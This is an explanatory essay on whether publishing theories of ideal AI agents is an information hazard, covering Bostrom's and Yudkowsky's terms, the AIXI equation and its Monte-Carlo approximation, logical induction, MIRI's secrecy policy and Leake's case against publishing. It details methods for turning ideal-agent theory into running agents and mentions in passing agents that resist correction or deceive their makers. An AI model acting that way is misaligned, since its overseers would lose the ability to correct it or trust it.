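# Information hazards in publishing theories of how to build AI agents

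## What an exfohazard is, and which parts of agent theory might be one

Some researchers try to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe by working out the mathematics of intelligent agents, and some of them keep part of what they find private. They worry that the same mathematics could help someone build a very powerful AI system before anyone knows how to control it. They call such a finding an "exfohazard", which means information that does not harm the person who learns it but harms society if it spreads.

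In a typical case, a researcher has a mathematical account of an ideal agent, one that would always choose well if it had unlimited time to compute. No machine can run this agent, but the researcher also has half a page of notes on a shortcut that might get something close to it running on ordinary hardware. Other safety researchers would like to see the notes, since a running agent is easier to study than an equation. An AI company that wants a stronger product might like them just as much. The researcher has to decide whether to post the notes, which may be worthless because nobody has tried the shortcut.

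### Bostrom's information hazards

The broader concept is the information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm done by false information as the obvious case. *Information Hazards* catalogues these risks without weighing the harms against the benefits. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to a hazard was to carry on as though it did not exist.

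A hazard is a risk, so the label can apply even if no harm occurs. The forum writer MichaelA, who summarised the concept for Convergence Analysis in 2020, gave the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that turns out to be safe. Writing that paper could still have been an information hazard. Without a specific reason to expect harm, however, he would use only the term "potential information hazard", because otherwise the label would apply to all of biology.

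Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted. He listed six forms, four of which are relevant to the theory of agents.

- An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk without any detailed specification. One of his examples is the thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb.
- A data hazard is specific data that creates a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
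- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility, even one that is already public. If all the talk about defence is about viral attacks, an attacker may conclude that viruses are the weapon to look into.
- A template hazard is a pattern that others can copy without anyone spelling it out. A bad role model is the standard case.

Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. He cited Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a researcher who announces a dangerous insight into agents but refuses to share it has already revealed that there is something to find.

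Abstract theory can be hazardous too. Bostrom used the term "development hazard" for the risk that progress in a field of knowledge leads to capabilities with bad consequences. His main example was the quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the Manhattan Project. He said the fields that might help the pioneers of AI include the foundations of probability theory, which is close to what agent theorists work on.

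### From "infohazard" to "exfohazard"

People soon shortened Bostrom's phrase to "infohazard", which also came to mean, first in fiction and then in conversation, knowledge that harms whoever learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, tried to clear up the ambiguity in a July 2022 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much agent theory first appears. The forum's index page on *Information Hazards* lists the post as "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info".

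Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear. His example was a spoiler, which someone halfway through a novel might pay a penny to avoid. He contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the recipe would do the average person no harm and might even be worth money, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. His more realistic example of this second kind of information was the DNA sequence of smallpox, which is also harmless to the person reading it.

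The best argument for having separate words is that spoilers and bomb recipes call for different precautions. A warning label is enough for a spoiler, because readers who want to avoid it will heed the label. Labeling a bomb recipe protects nobody, because the people most eager to read past the label are those who should not see the recipe. Whoever holds such information can only limit who gets it.

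The name took a few attempts. Yudkowsky preferred "sociohazard" among the early suggestions, but liked "outfohazard" better when a user named shminux proposed it. He then noticed that his mind kept turning "outfohazard" into "exfohazard", and guessed that this was what the word should be.

Several readers thought the change was a mistake. They pointed out that Bostrom's paper had already defined the term, and that people in biodefence used "infohazard" in his sense, for things like the smallpox genome. They thought the new name should go to the rarer case, knowledge that harms the knower, for which "cognitohazard" had been available since a 2020 LessWrong post. The summary for Convergence Analysis, from the same year, had treated the narrow use of "infohazard" as a misunderstanding, since harm to the knower is only part of what Bostrom described.

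A sharper complaint concerned the word "hazard" itself. If a piece of information is harmless to the person who hears it and somebody else wants to keep it from them, ordinary English calls it a secret. To call it a hazard makes the person who suppresses it sound like a protector, and an organisation could use the word to cover up its own misconduct. This complaint lands harder on Bostrom's term than on Yudkowsky's. Under Bostrom's definition the harm need only fall on someone: he mentions the job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more, and the criminal for whom it is a hazard that the police might learn where he is. An exfohazard has to harm society, and that is a claim other people can dispute. (They may not get far, since the person who makes the claim often cannot show the evidence without giving away the secret.)

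The word "exfohazard" caught on only in part. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, the AI company Conjecture published an "Internal Infohazard Policy", and "infohazard" is still more common among later titles in LessWrong's index. For research on agents, the narrower "exfohazard" is more useful, though a person who spreads a recipe for dangerous AI may suffer from it along with everyone else. MichaelA's summary covers this case, since the harm comes from a catastrophe that the knowledge made more likely, not from the knowing itself.

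### Agents, ideal theories and shortcuts

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. *Agent foundations*, a short introduction to the field of that name, describes agents more loosely as "minds that try to make stuff that they want happen". Agents range from a chess program to a hypothetical system that runs a company by itself.

An ideal agent theory is a mathematical statement of what an agent should do, with no limit on computation. The simplest example is the rule of expected utility. For each available action *a*, the agent takes the value *U* of every possible outcome *o*, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

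EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. The rule fits on one line and settles every choice, provided that someone supplies the probabilities and the values and that the agent can finish the sum. Usually it can't. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each step and can make ten possible observations after each action. To look twenty steps ahead it must weigh 100 to the power of 20 different futures, a number with forty zeros. (AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, also works out its probabilities from scratch, which no computer can do exactly.)

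Ideal theories ignore more than the limits on computing time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, lists the simplifying assumptions of the traditional model: the agent is outside its environment, can model that environment in every detail, and never has to reason about its own parts. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and its own parts are physical things that can change or work against each other.

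An implementation heuristic is a practical shortcut that lets a real computer approximate what an ideal agent theory prescribes. In the example above, one heuristic would be to sample a few thousand futures at random. Another is to assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Engineers call a problem of that form a Markov decision process. The assumption holds exactly for many video games and closely enough for some robotics tasks, and many working algorithms rely on it. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on ideal agents, writes in his post *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that Markov decision processes are much less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but probably far more useful in practice.

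### Where in the theory the danger might lie

Wyeth's earlier post *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* sorts theories of rational choice into three levels. Action theory is about the best action, and it treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the universe, as the expected-utility rule does. Policy theory is about the best policy, meaning the rule that picks the actions, in a world where the policy is partly visible from outside. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a being that can simulate the player predicts their choice and uses that prediction to decide what to put in a box before they choose. Agent theory is about the best thing to build, given that it will be a physical object and its program must run on a real machine.

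By Wyeth's account, all of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards, rests on action theory. He knows of no useful application of policy theory in industry. Agent theory has no general formal statement, and the attempts at one do not seem to him to have inspired any algorithms. If he is right, an exfohazard is more likely to be an improvement to the simplified theory than an answer to the deep questions about embedded agents. But this record does little to guarantee that work on those questions is safe, because the first theory to produce a working algorithm at a level where none has yet done so would be a large step.

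Wyeth's later post gives three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence could become practical advice. First, the theory's definitions should be robust, so that arbitrary choices in the mathematics make little difference. The Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, easily meets this standard because the number of symbols on its tape does not affect what it can compute. Second, an agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves open. Third, the theory should have a smooth version of the problem, which he calls a continuous relaxation. Nearly all modern machine learning improves a system by small steps along a gradient, and a problem made up of separate yes-or-no choices has no gradient to follow.

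He describes the post as an attempt to work through his own confusion, so these are only one researcher's criteria. They still suggest where to look for exfohazards. A theory that meets two of the standards but fails on smoothness may be useless to an engineer until someone finds a smooth version, which might be short enough to fit in a forum post.

The same research can produce both useful and dangerous shortcuts. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while capabilities research aims to make them more powerful, whatever they pursue. These definitions depend on the researcher's aims, but people with other aims may use the results. For example, a smooth version of an agent theory would let a safety researcher train a small agent and see whether it resists correction, but it would also let a company train a big one. Wyeth thinks his standards carry slightly different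 weights for alignment and capabilities research.

A theory can be good for describing agents without being good for building them, and Wyeth's introduction to his series, *Meta-theory of rationality*, leaves open how closely the two should be linked. Much safety work needs a theory that describes agents. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, from March 2026, he gives a reason to study an agent that nobody can build: AIXI pursues only its reward signal, so it is very hard to persuade oneself that it is friendly. He also says that it often takes a lot of work to get from this kind of thinking to systems that are real, efficient "or even finite". An author can publish the description without doing that work, but then cannot test it on a running system. Wyeth wants decision theories tested early, because otherwise he does not see how an alignment method that rests on one could be ready in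 time. He also suggests that conceptual progress on algorithms may be net positive for alignment, since people would understand a system with separate, known components better than one large black box.

### Between an idea and a blueprint

In Bostrom's scheme, the published theory of an ideal agent is at most an idea hazard, because it gives a general approach but no way to carry it out. A complete design, with the code, settings and trained weights, would be a data hazard, because whoever has it can use it. The shortcut in the half page of notes falls between the two. It is more specific than an idea, because it identifies which part of an impossible calculation to drop and what to put in its place, but somebody still has to write the program, pay for the hardware and find out by trial which settings work.

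How much of that distance remains depends on the reader. Bostrom observed that a bare idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer requires". Half a page could be nearly as useful as a detailed design to a company with thousands of processors and staff who try new training methods every week, though a hobbyist could do little with it. Anyone who posts publicly has to plan for the best-prepared reader, because they cannot choose who reads the post.

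A post can also be an attention hazard, even if it adds no new information. The shortcut may already be in an old paper that nobody reads, but a specialist who singles it out from hundreds as worth trying still saves someone a long search. A small group that openly goes from theorem to working demonstration creates a template hazard, because it shows other groups how to organise such work even if it withholds the code.

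Bostrom's weapons, such as smallpox, are known to be deadly, but the shortcut in the notes is untested, so the researcher who wrote them doesn't know whether it works or whether there is anything to hide. In MichaelA's terms, she may have only a potential information hazard. She could find out more by building the agent or by showing the notes to colleagues who can judge them. However, building the agent brings the shortcut closer to a usable design, and showing the notes to colleagues means more people could leak it.

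## From an ideal agent to a working program

AIXI is a good test of how much a theory of agents helps someone build one, because all the work that led from equation to program is old and public. Marcus Hutter proposed this ideal agent in 2000. In 2009 he and others released a program that approximates it, and the program learned to play a few simple games. Comparing the two shows which parts of the program came from the theory and which they had to find elsewhere.

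### The AIXI equation

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and gets back an observation and a reward, which is just a number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. At the start it knows nothing about the environment except that some computer program could generate it. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the agent's choice at cycle *t* as a single line of mathematics, which is easier to read as two:

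*aₜ* = argmax(*aₜ*) Σ(*oₜrₜ*) … max(*aₜ₊ₘ*) Σ(*oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ*) [*rₜ* + … + *rₜ₊ₘ*] × *W*

*W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₜ₊ₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ*

The brackets after each max or Σ in the first line show what it runs over.

- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward, and the subscript gives the cycle.
- *t* is the present cycle, and *m* is the horizon, the number of further cycles the agent looks ahead.
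- *q* is a program, used here as a guess about how the environment works. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a mathematical computer that can run any program. Given *q* and a list of actions, *U* prints the observations and rewards that would follow if the guess were right.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit.
- Σ adds up over everything the environment might do, and max takes the best of the agent's options. Argmax returns the action that achieves the best value, not the value itself.

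Starting with the innermost term, AIXI takes one possible future and finds every program that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far and would go on to produce that future. It adds up those programs' weights to get *W*, which measures how plausible the future is, and multiplies *W* by the total reward. It then works backwards from the last cycle to the present, alternating sums and maxima, to get one value for each action available now. This assumes that the agent will also choose well later.

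The weights are a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Suppose only two programs fit the past, a 10-bit program in which the left lever gives a reward and a 13-bit program in which the right lever does. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so AIXI pulls the left lever unless the right lever's reward is more than eight times as large.

This crude preference for short programs is very effective. If a program of *K* bits can produce the environment, the sum of AIXI's expected squared prediction errors over all time is at most *K* × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the total is therefore at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

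### Why no computer can run it

The number of possible futures grows explosively, but a big enough computer could finish any finite look-ahead. The sum over programs is harder, because there are infinitely many programs and the only general way to find out what one prints is to run it. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. If a program has printed nothing for a year, there may be no way to tell whether it belongs in the sum.

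Some incomputable quantities are "limit computable", meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015) argued in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research. They then proved that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable.

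One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, in which case either will do, but no algorithm can reliably establish that they are tied. The other is that, for agents with an infinite horizon, the standard definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by accepting an action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and by defining value step by step instead of over the whole infinite future. The resulting agent is limit computable.

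This theorem bears on whether the ideal can guide practice, but Joel Veness and his co-authors did not need it to build a working approximation, which they first released six years earlier. Leike and Hutter cite that approximation as an impressive application. The theorem gives engineers no estimate of how long the running answers take to become any good.

### The Monte-Carlo approximation

Veness and colleagues treated AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that they could approximate by any method that worked. They split the equation into a learning half, the weighted sum over programs, and a planning half, the alternating sums and maxima, and found a substitute for each that needed less computation.

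For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models called prediction suffix trees. Such a tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the last few bits. For example, one branch might give a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is a 1 after a 1 followed by a 0. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a 1 has followed a context six times out of nine, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is (6 + ½) / (9 + 1), or 0.65. Bigger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

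There are still far too many trees to go through one at a time. For trees that look back *D* bits, that would take on the order of 2^(2^*D*) steps, and the group set *D* at 96 for most of the games. Context tree weighting, a 1995 algorithm for predicting binary sequences, computes exactly the same sum in a number of steps proportional to *D*. Because the trees overlap, the algorithm can keep one large tree and, at each branching point, blend the prediction for stopping there with the prediction for looking further back. The group adapted it to agents by letting it use the agent's actions as context without predicting them.

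For planning, they replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with random sampling, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from. Their search is a version of UCT, a 2006 algorithm that had done well in programs for the board game Go. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the present and follow the most promising branches already in the tree.
2. Add one new branch at the end.
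3. From there, play on with random actions up to the horizon, and let the learned model supply the observations and rewards.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimate at every point along the path.

In the first step, "most promising" means the action with the highest score on this formula:

score(*a*) = average reward after *a*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, + *C* × √(log *T* / *Tₐ*)

*T* is the number of times the search has reached this point, and *Tₐ* is the number of times it has tried action *a* from there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant *C* sets the weight of that term. The estimates would converge on those of the full look-ahead given unlimited time, but the search can stop early and return the best action found so far.

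Sampling takes far less computation than a full search. In the group's version of Pacman, the agent has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, and it looks four cycles ahead. Even without counting the different rewards, a full search would cover 2^72 futures (about 4.7 × 10^21), while the agent sampled 500.

The group also took a third shortcut, which isn't in the equation. In theory AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, because it takes into account that exploring now might bring rewards later. An agent that plans only four cycles ahead usually can't foresee those rewards. So the group made it act at random some of the time while it was learning, very often at first and less as it gained experience.

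### What the program could do

The group tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other, and the agent can listen, for a small penalty, before it opens a door. An "extended" version adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while seated but must stand up before it can open a door. In tic-tac-toe, the agent's opponent moved at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent tended to repeat rock after winning with it. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the opponent played an optimal strategy, but the agent always moved second, and a perfect second player can still win an average of 1/18 of a chip per round.

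Running on an ordinary eight-core workstation of the time, the agent came close to the best possible score on all but Pacman. The last column of the table gives its score when the group replaced the tree search with a much simpler method, which averages the results of random play after each possible first move.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Seconds per move | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simple sampling |
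| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

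Only the extended tiger problem, where the agent has to act in the right order, clearly needed the tree search. Simple sampling did about as well on most of the others. Veness and colleagues attribute this to having chosen modest problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. They also compared the agent with two existing learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and it matched or beat both wherever they could run the comparison. These results are decent evidence for the design, though the researchers had to write their own versions of the competing algorithms.

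Pacman was the hard case, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only adjacent walls and things in its direct line of sight, though it could also faintly smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes dithered in long empty corridors. Its model looked back only 96 bits, which is fewer than four cycles of Pacman at 26 bits per cycle.

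The group acknowledged that, because of its learning half, the agent does badly in any environment that a short suffix tree cannot predict. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### What a cautious author could have kept back

The obvious choice for a researcher who worries about exfohazards is to publish the equation that states the goal and keep private the shortcuts needed to run it. Nobody can run the equation without those shortcuts, but other people can use it to prove results about ideal agents, including troubling results about how such agents would treat their makers.

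But the AIXI case makes the division look less clean. Context tree weighting had been public for fourteen years when the group first released its paper, and UCT for three. The group chose these two algorithms out of many, changed them so that they would work together, and provided evidence that the combination learns. Half a page would probably have been enough to describe the choice and the changes. The tests took much more work, and they settled a question that Veness and colleagues describe as open until then, whether AIXI could lead to practical algorithms at all. An author who wanted to keep the work secret would therefore have had to hide both the method and the fact that it works.

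Although the equation is abstract, anyone who reads it can also see that it has a learning part and a planning part, and that each needs a replacement that requires less computation. Someone who knew both the data-compression literature and the Go literature was well placed to find those replacements.

An author might also hesitate to publish the list of improvements at the end of the paper, because a reader who wanted a stronger agent could work through it. Veness and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn how to play out its simulated futures instead of playing them at random, which helped in the cheese maze in early experiments. They suggest running the search on many processors at once, for which they had a prototype. They also note that two predictive models can be merged with a weighted average, so anyone with a better predictor could add it to the agent.

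They published everything, including the code, and people still work on the method publicly. *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, by a programmer who signs as Noah (2026), announced a free library that includes a version of the agent. In his own benchmarks, this version runs faster and uses less memory than the original.

### Logical induction, computable and still impractical

Logical induction, unlike AIXI, is computable, but it has not been far easier to turn into a program, which suggests that computability is not the main obstacle. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they believe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be as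 sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they haven't worked it out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits from those prices. A strategy is reasonably fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Any reasoner that meets this condition learns to predict the outputs of long computations before they finish, and to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If the late digits of π look random to every fast method, it also learns to give each claim of the form "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent.

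The paper includes an algorithm that meets the condition and that a computer could in principle run. Garrabrant and colleagues nonetheless call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources, it has no way to decide which questions deserve thought, and its good properties are guaranteed only in the long run, which may be very long.

The uncomputable theory led to a program that plays Pacman, while the computable one led to nothing an engineer would use. A plausible explanation is that AIXI breaks into prediction and search, which other fields had worked on for decades, whereas nobody had spent decades looking for an efficient way to run a market that no fast trader can beat. A proof that a new theory is uncomputable is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to publish. Anyone judging the theory will learn more by checking whether the parts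 that need the most computation resemble problems that others can already solve efficiently.

*Logical Induction* came from five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the theory of alignment, which checked the result for danger before publication. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, later said that it had done this "paranoidly" for work that involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which is even less useful to engineers. Her remark appears in MIRI's 2018 strategy update, whose lead author, Nate Soares (2018), agrees that people who work on machine learning have no use for logical induction, and adds that they were never meant to. In his view, the work made the five researchers less confused about how a reasoner could sensibly hold such beliefs at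 all.

### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

MIRI used the check to try to guard against something that reading the theorems would not reveal. Soares explains the problem with two analogies while defending MIRI's decision to keep most of its results internal by default.

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds. Each operation takes a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, and returns a new pair of bounds. For example, the square root of a number between 2 and 3 is between 1.41 and 1.74. It took careful thought to invent this method, which is useful to anyone who must be certain that an error stays small, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Soares says that if insights into alignment are like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can, since they would make AI safer without making it more powerful.

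Probability theory, by contrast, can't identify a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does while hardly thinking about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Such an insight is of no direct use to an engineer when it appears, but decades later a whole industry depends on it. If insights into alignment are like that, it is much less clear that publishing them does good.

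Soares thinks it is very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight will be, because that depends on which other ideas it makes possible, perhaps five or ten years later. AIXI illustrates this. When Hutter proposed it in 2000, one of the two algorithms that would make it run was already five years old, and the other would not exist for another six. Someone who studied the equation for signs of danger that year could have understood it perfectly and still not foreseen the second algorithm.

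Some insights are easier than others to judge safe to publish. Interval arithmetic, for example, adds work to every calculation and removes none, which was obvious when it was invented. A result that only adds a check or a bound to a system is probably just as easy to judge safe. A result that replaces a hard problem with an easier one, or shows that two problems are the same, deserves more suspicion. This is a rough test that would have flagged much harmless mathematics but not the basic rules of probability, which don't replace any problem with another.

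Soares acknowledges that the analogy also depends on timing, because an insight like probability theory takes years to lead to more powerful systems. If existing methods are about to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, there isn't enough time for that, and the worry largely disappears. He accepted in 2018 that this might well be the case. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he was not comfortable with a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

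### AIXI Labs and the language models

Eight years later, a group that studies AIXI chose to publish openly for that very reason. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that announced itself in a forum post in July 2026, wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, and to develop remedies. According to its job advertisement, it has a core team of three: Cole Wyeth as director, Marcus Hutter as head of research, and the researcher Aram Ebtekar. They plan to prove things about variants of AIXI and apply the best ideas to agents built on large language models. The lab contrasts its openness with MIRI's position in 2018, and its main reason for publishing is that AGI will probably arrive too soon for the theory to speed anything up.

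One reader of the announcement called the project "a bit precarious". He asked whether things would go well if the lab made a variant of AIXI that actually worked. He also asked what the lab would do with discoveries that made such agents more capable, since he regarded them as sociopathic by construction. The lab first replied that working approximations were not part of the agenda. He objected that any real system has to be an approximation. The lab conceded this, but said it would not argue for training language models to be more like AIXI and, if anything, would argue against it.

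In a longer reply, the writer called the concern "not entirely unfounded", since some would say that people steeped in agent foundations or AIXI had played key roles at the companies that scaled AI up, and an older startup, Q Labs, openly wants to create AIXI. The writer thought that only useless alignment research could be entirely free of such worries. The writer also said that language models, which already exist, are the best known approximation of AIXI, and that the lab is trying to develop the theory that explains them. Engineers, the writer added, usually build a capability before theorists can explain it.

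Recent history supports that last claim. Deep learning is the method behind language models, and *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) credits the field's theory with scaling laws, which are statistical regularities in how performance improves with size, but with only a rudimentary account of how training produces a capable system. *Quick Paper Review* describes widespread pessimism about such theory, even among the people who build the systems, who have so far managed without it.

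Still, the lab's two defences are in tension. If AIXI is the right theory of what language models do, then it looks a lot like probability theory in Soares's analogy, a body of ideas that engineers could eventually use to think about their systems and improve them. The claim that the theory merely explains existing models is therefore a weak defence by itself, and the lab's case depends almost entirely on the claim that time is short.

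The second claim has grown stronger, though it was never certain. In mid-2025 Wyeth put the chance of AGI within the next few years at under half, which he thought high enough to justify releasing safety research as fast as possible. By the time of the announcement he was increasingly convinced that AGI might come quite soon, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models had led to poor predictions. But some of the lab's benefits also need time, and AIXI Labs says its remedies seem likely to succeed only if AGI takes slightly longer to arrive. There may be a delay that is long enough for those remedies to work but too short to help the other side, but the window is narrow. This problem affects the lab's other aim, persuading scientists that the danger is real, less because that aim could succeed quickly and depends on publication.

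Another commenter doubted the link between AIXI and real systems. He accepted that one can define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but saw little reason to think that AI systems trained by popular methods will do so as they improve. AIXI tries to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to show a system what they want. To keep that signal meaningful, they train the model on a large amount of text and then reward it on short, separate tasks that people can judge. He expects developers to keep using this method until another one solves the same problem. If he is right, AIXI theory is less hazardous than its critics fear and less useful than the lab hopes, since both the hazard and the usefulness depend on how closely AIXI resembles the systems that companies build.

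The dominance of language models makes secrecy harder to justify for most of agent theory. In 2009 an approximation of AIXI was a serious candidate for a general learning agent. A new approximation today has to compete with methods on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and the 2009 one, which used a suffix tree with a 96-bit memory, cannot. Even a good idea would matter only after someone had rebuilt a great deal around it.

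Language models make the worry worse in one respect, because they are extremely good predictors and the predictor was the 2009 agent's greatest weakness. Another reader of the announcement proposed repeating the old experiment with a language model, which would suggest the possible actions and write the programs that calculate the reward. He thought the result would fall short of superintelligence but would be good enough for studying safety. The lab replied that it already had a name for more or less this idea, MC-AIXI-LLM. Since language models already handle the learning half well, the notes most worth a second thought before posting are those on the planning half, especially any that explain how to make an existing language model pursue a goal over a long period.

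## Deciding whether to publish one partial idea

A researcher with half a page of notes has to decide whether to publish them, whatever she thinks of agent theory in general. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake told LessWrong readers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and to keep it to themselves if it doesn't. Leake thinks nearly every idea about AI fails this test, including most of what people post as alignment research.

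This is a harder test than whether an idea helps alignment at all. Leake needs alignment researchers to succeed before anyone builds an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An idea that saves the researchers a year therefore does harm if it saves the AI companies two.

### Why Leake expects most ideas to fail

She argues that most readers who could use a public idea would use it for capabilities, because far more people, with far more money, are trying to build a superintelligence of any kind than an aligned one. She adds that changing a few parts of an alignment design, by mistake or on purpose, turns it into a design for an unaligned system, and she knows of no alignment plan that fails harmlessly when people get it wrong.

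She also suspects that people who work on alignment tend to think more clearly than people who don't. If so, they are more likely to have already worked out what they need, and they learn less from a public post than everyone else does.

The point about clear thinking is the weakest of these. A commenter on her post observed that a capabilities researcher can check an idea by changing a model and seeing whether its prediction errors fall, whereas nobody has a comparable test for a theory of how an AI might deceive its makers. Without such a test, alignment researchers may rely more than capabilities researchers on other people to check their ideas.

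The head count is better, but another commenter used it to argue against her. Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and are equally good. If every safety researcher worked on capabilities full time, capabilities research would go about 10 percent faster, and a ten-year effort would end about eleven months early. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved the speed of their work, a ten-year safety effort would take twenty years.

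Nobody offered evidence that silence would halve the speed of safety research. But if silence slowed it by nearly that much, Leake's rule would make sense only if safety researchers help capabilities more by accident than they could by trying. One reader thought this had already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF came out of safety research, and OpenAI used it to turn a strange text predictor into a popular product. The commenter who had done the arithmetic was sceptical of the example.

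Leake allows exceptions that cover much of agent theory. When a reader asked what was good to publish, she named work on which goal to give an AI, rather than how to make the AI adopt it. Her examples included decision theory, embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that cannot model their whole environment. She warned that an irresponsible company could still misuse some of this work. Other readers doubted the list, and one thought that merely mentioning agency in connection with AI advances capabilities. The exception is little help to the researcher with the notes, because her idea is a way to get an agent running.

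### Her replies to the objections

One argument for posting the notes anyway is that the idea is already public. Leake answers that "public" is a matter of degree. Few people focus on the ideas that would help them most, so a reminder can do harm even if it contains nothing new. If a ship has 85 percent sailed, she writes, let's not bring that up to 87. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and Leake's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one old paper settles the matter. But a reminder also helps alignment researchers who haven't read the old paper, so her reply doesn't show whether posting would do more harm than good.

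Others say that their idea is unlikely to have much effect. Leake thinks this is the wrong thing to look at. What matters is whether the effect is in the right direction, and if it isn't, the distance "doesn't matter a whole lot". The overall chance of disaster depends on many small contributions, and she is willing to steer capabilities researchers away from useful concepts even if her own influence is tiny. She says much the same to people who think superintelligence is far off: she disagrees with them, but helping capabilities more than alignment would be bad even if they were right. (AIXI Labs has the opposite excuse, that AGI is too close for theory to speed it up, and her reply doesn't cover that.)

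The most serious objection is that nobody could solve alignment if nobody published. Leake concedes that solving it would be harder, but not impossible, and says the present habit of casual posting is worse. She also admits that no infrastructure exists for sharing such research privately. Until it does, she advises people to keep their ideas to themselves or, if that is too hard, to stop thinking about AI and get into a computer game.

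This objection is weak when applied to a single researcher, because the field can do without her half page, but it is strong against a rule meant for nearly everyone. Leake defends the rule by saying that the alternative is worse, which is the very point her critics deny. In the comments, she described a more modest purpose. She wanted to prompt thought in people who don't weigh the decision at all or who overestimate the good that publishing does.

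### A model of one decision

A small model makes the test exact. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and neither Leake nor her critics use it.

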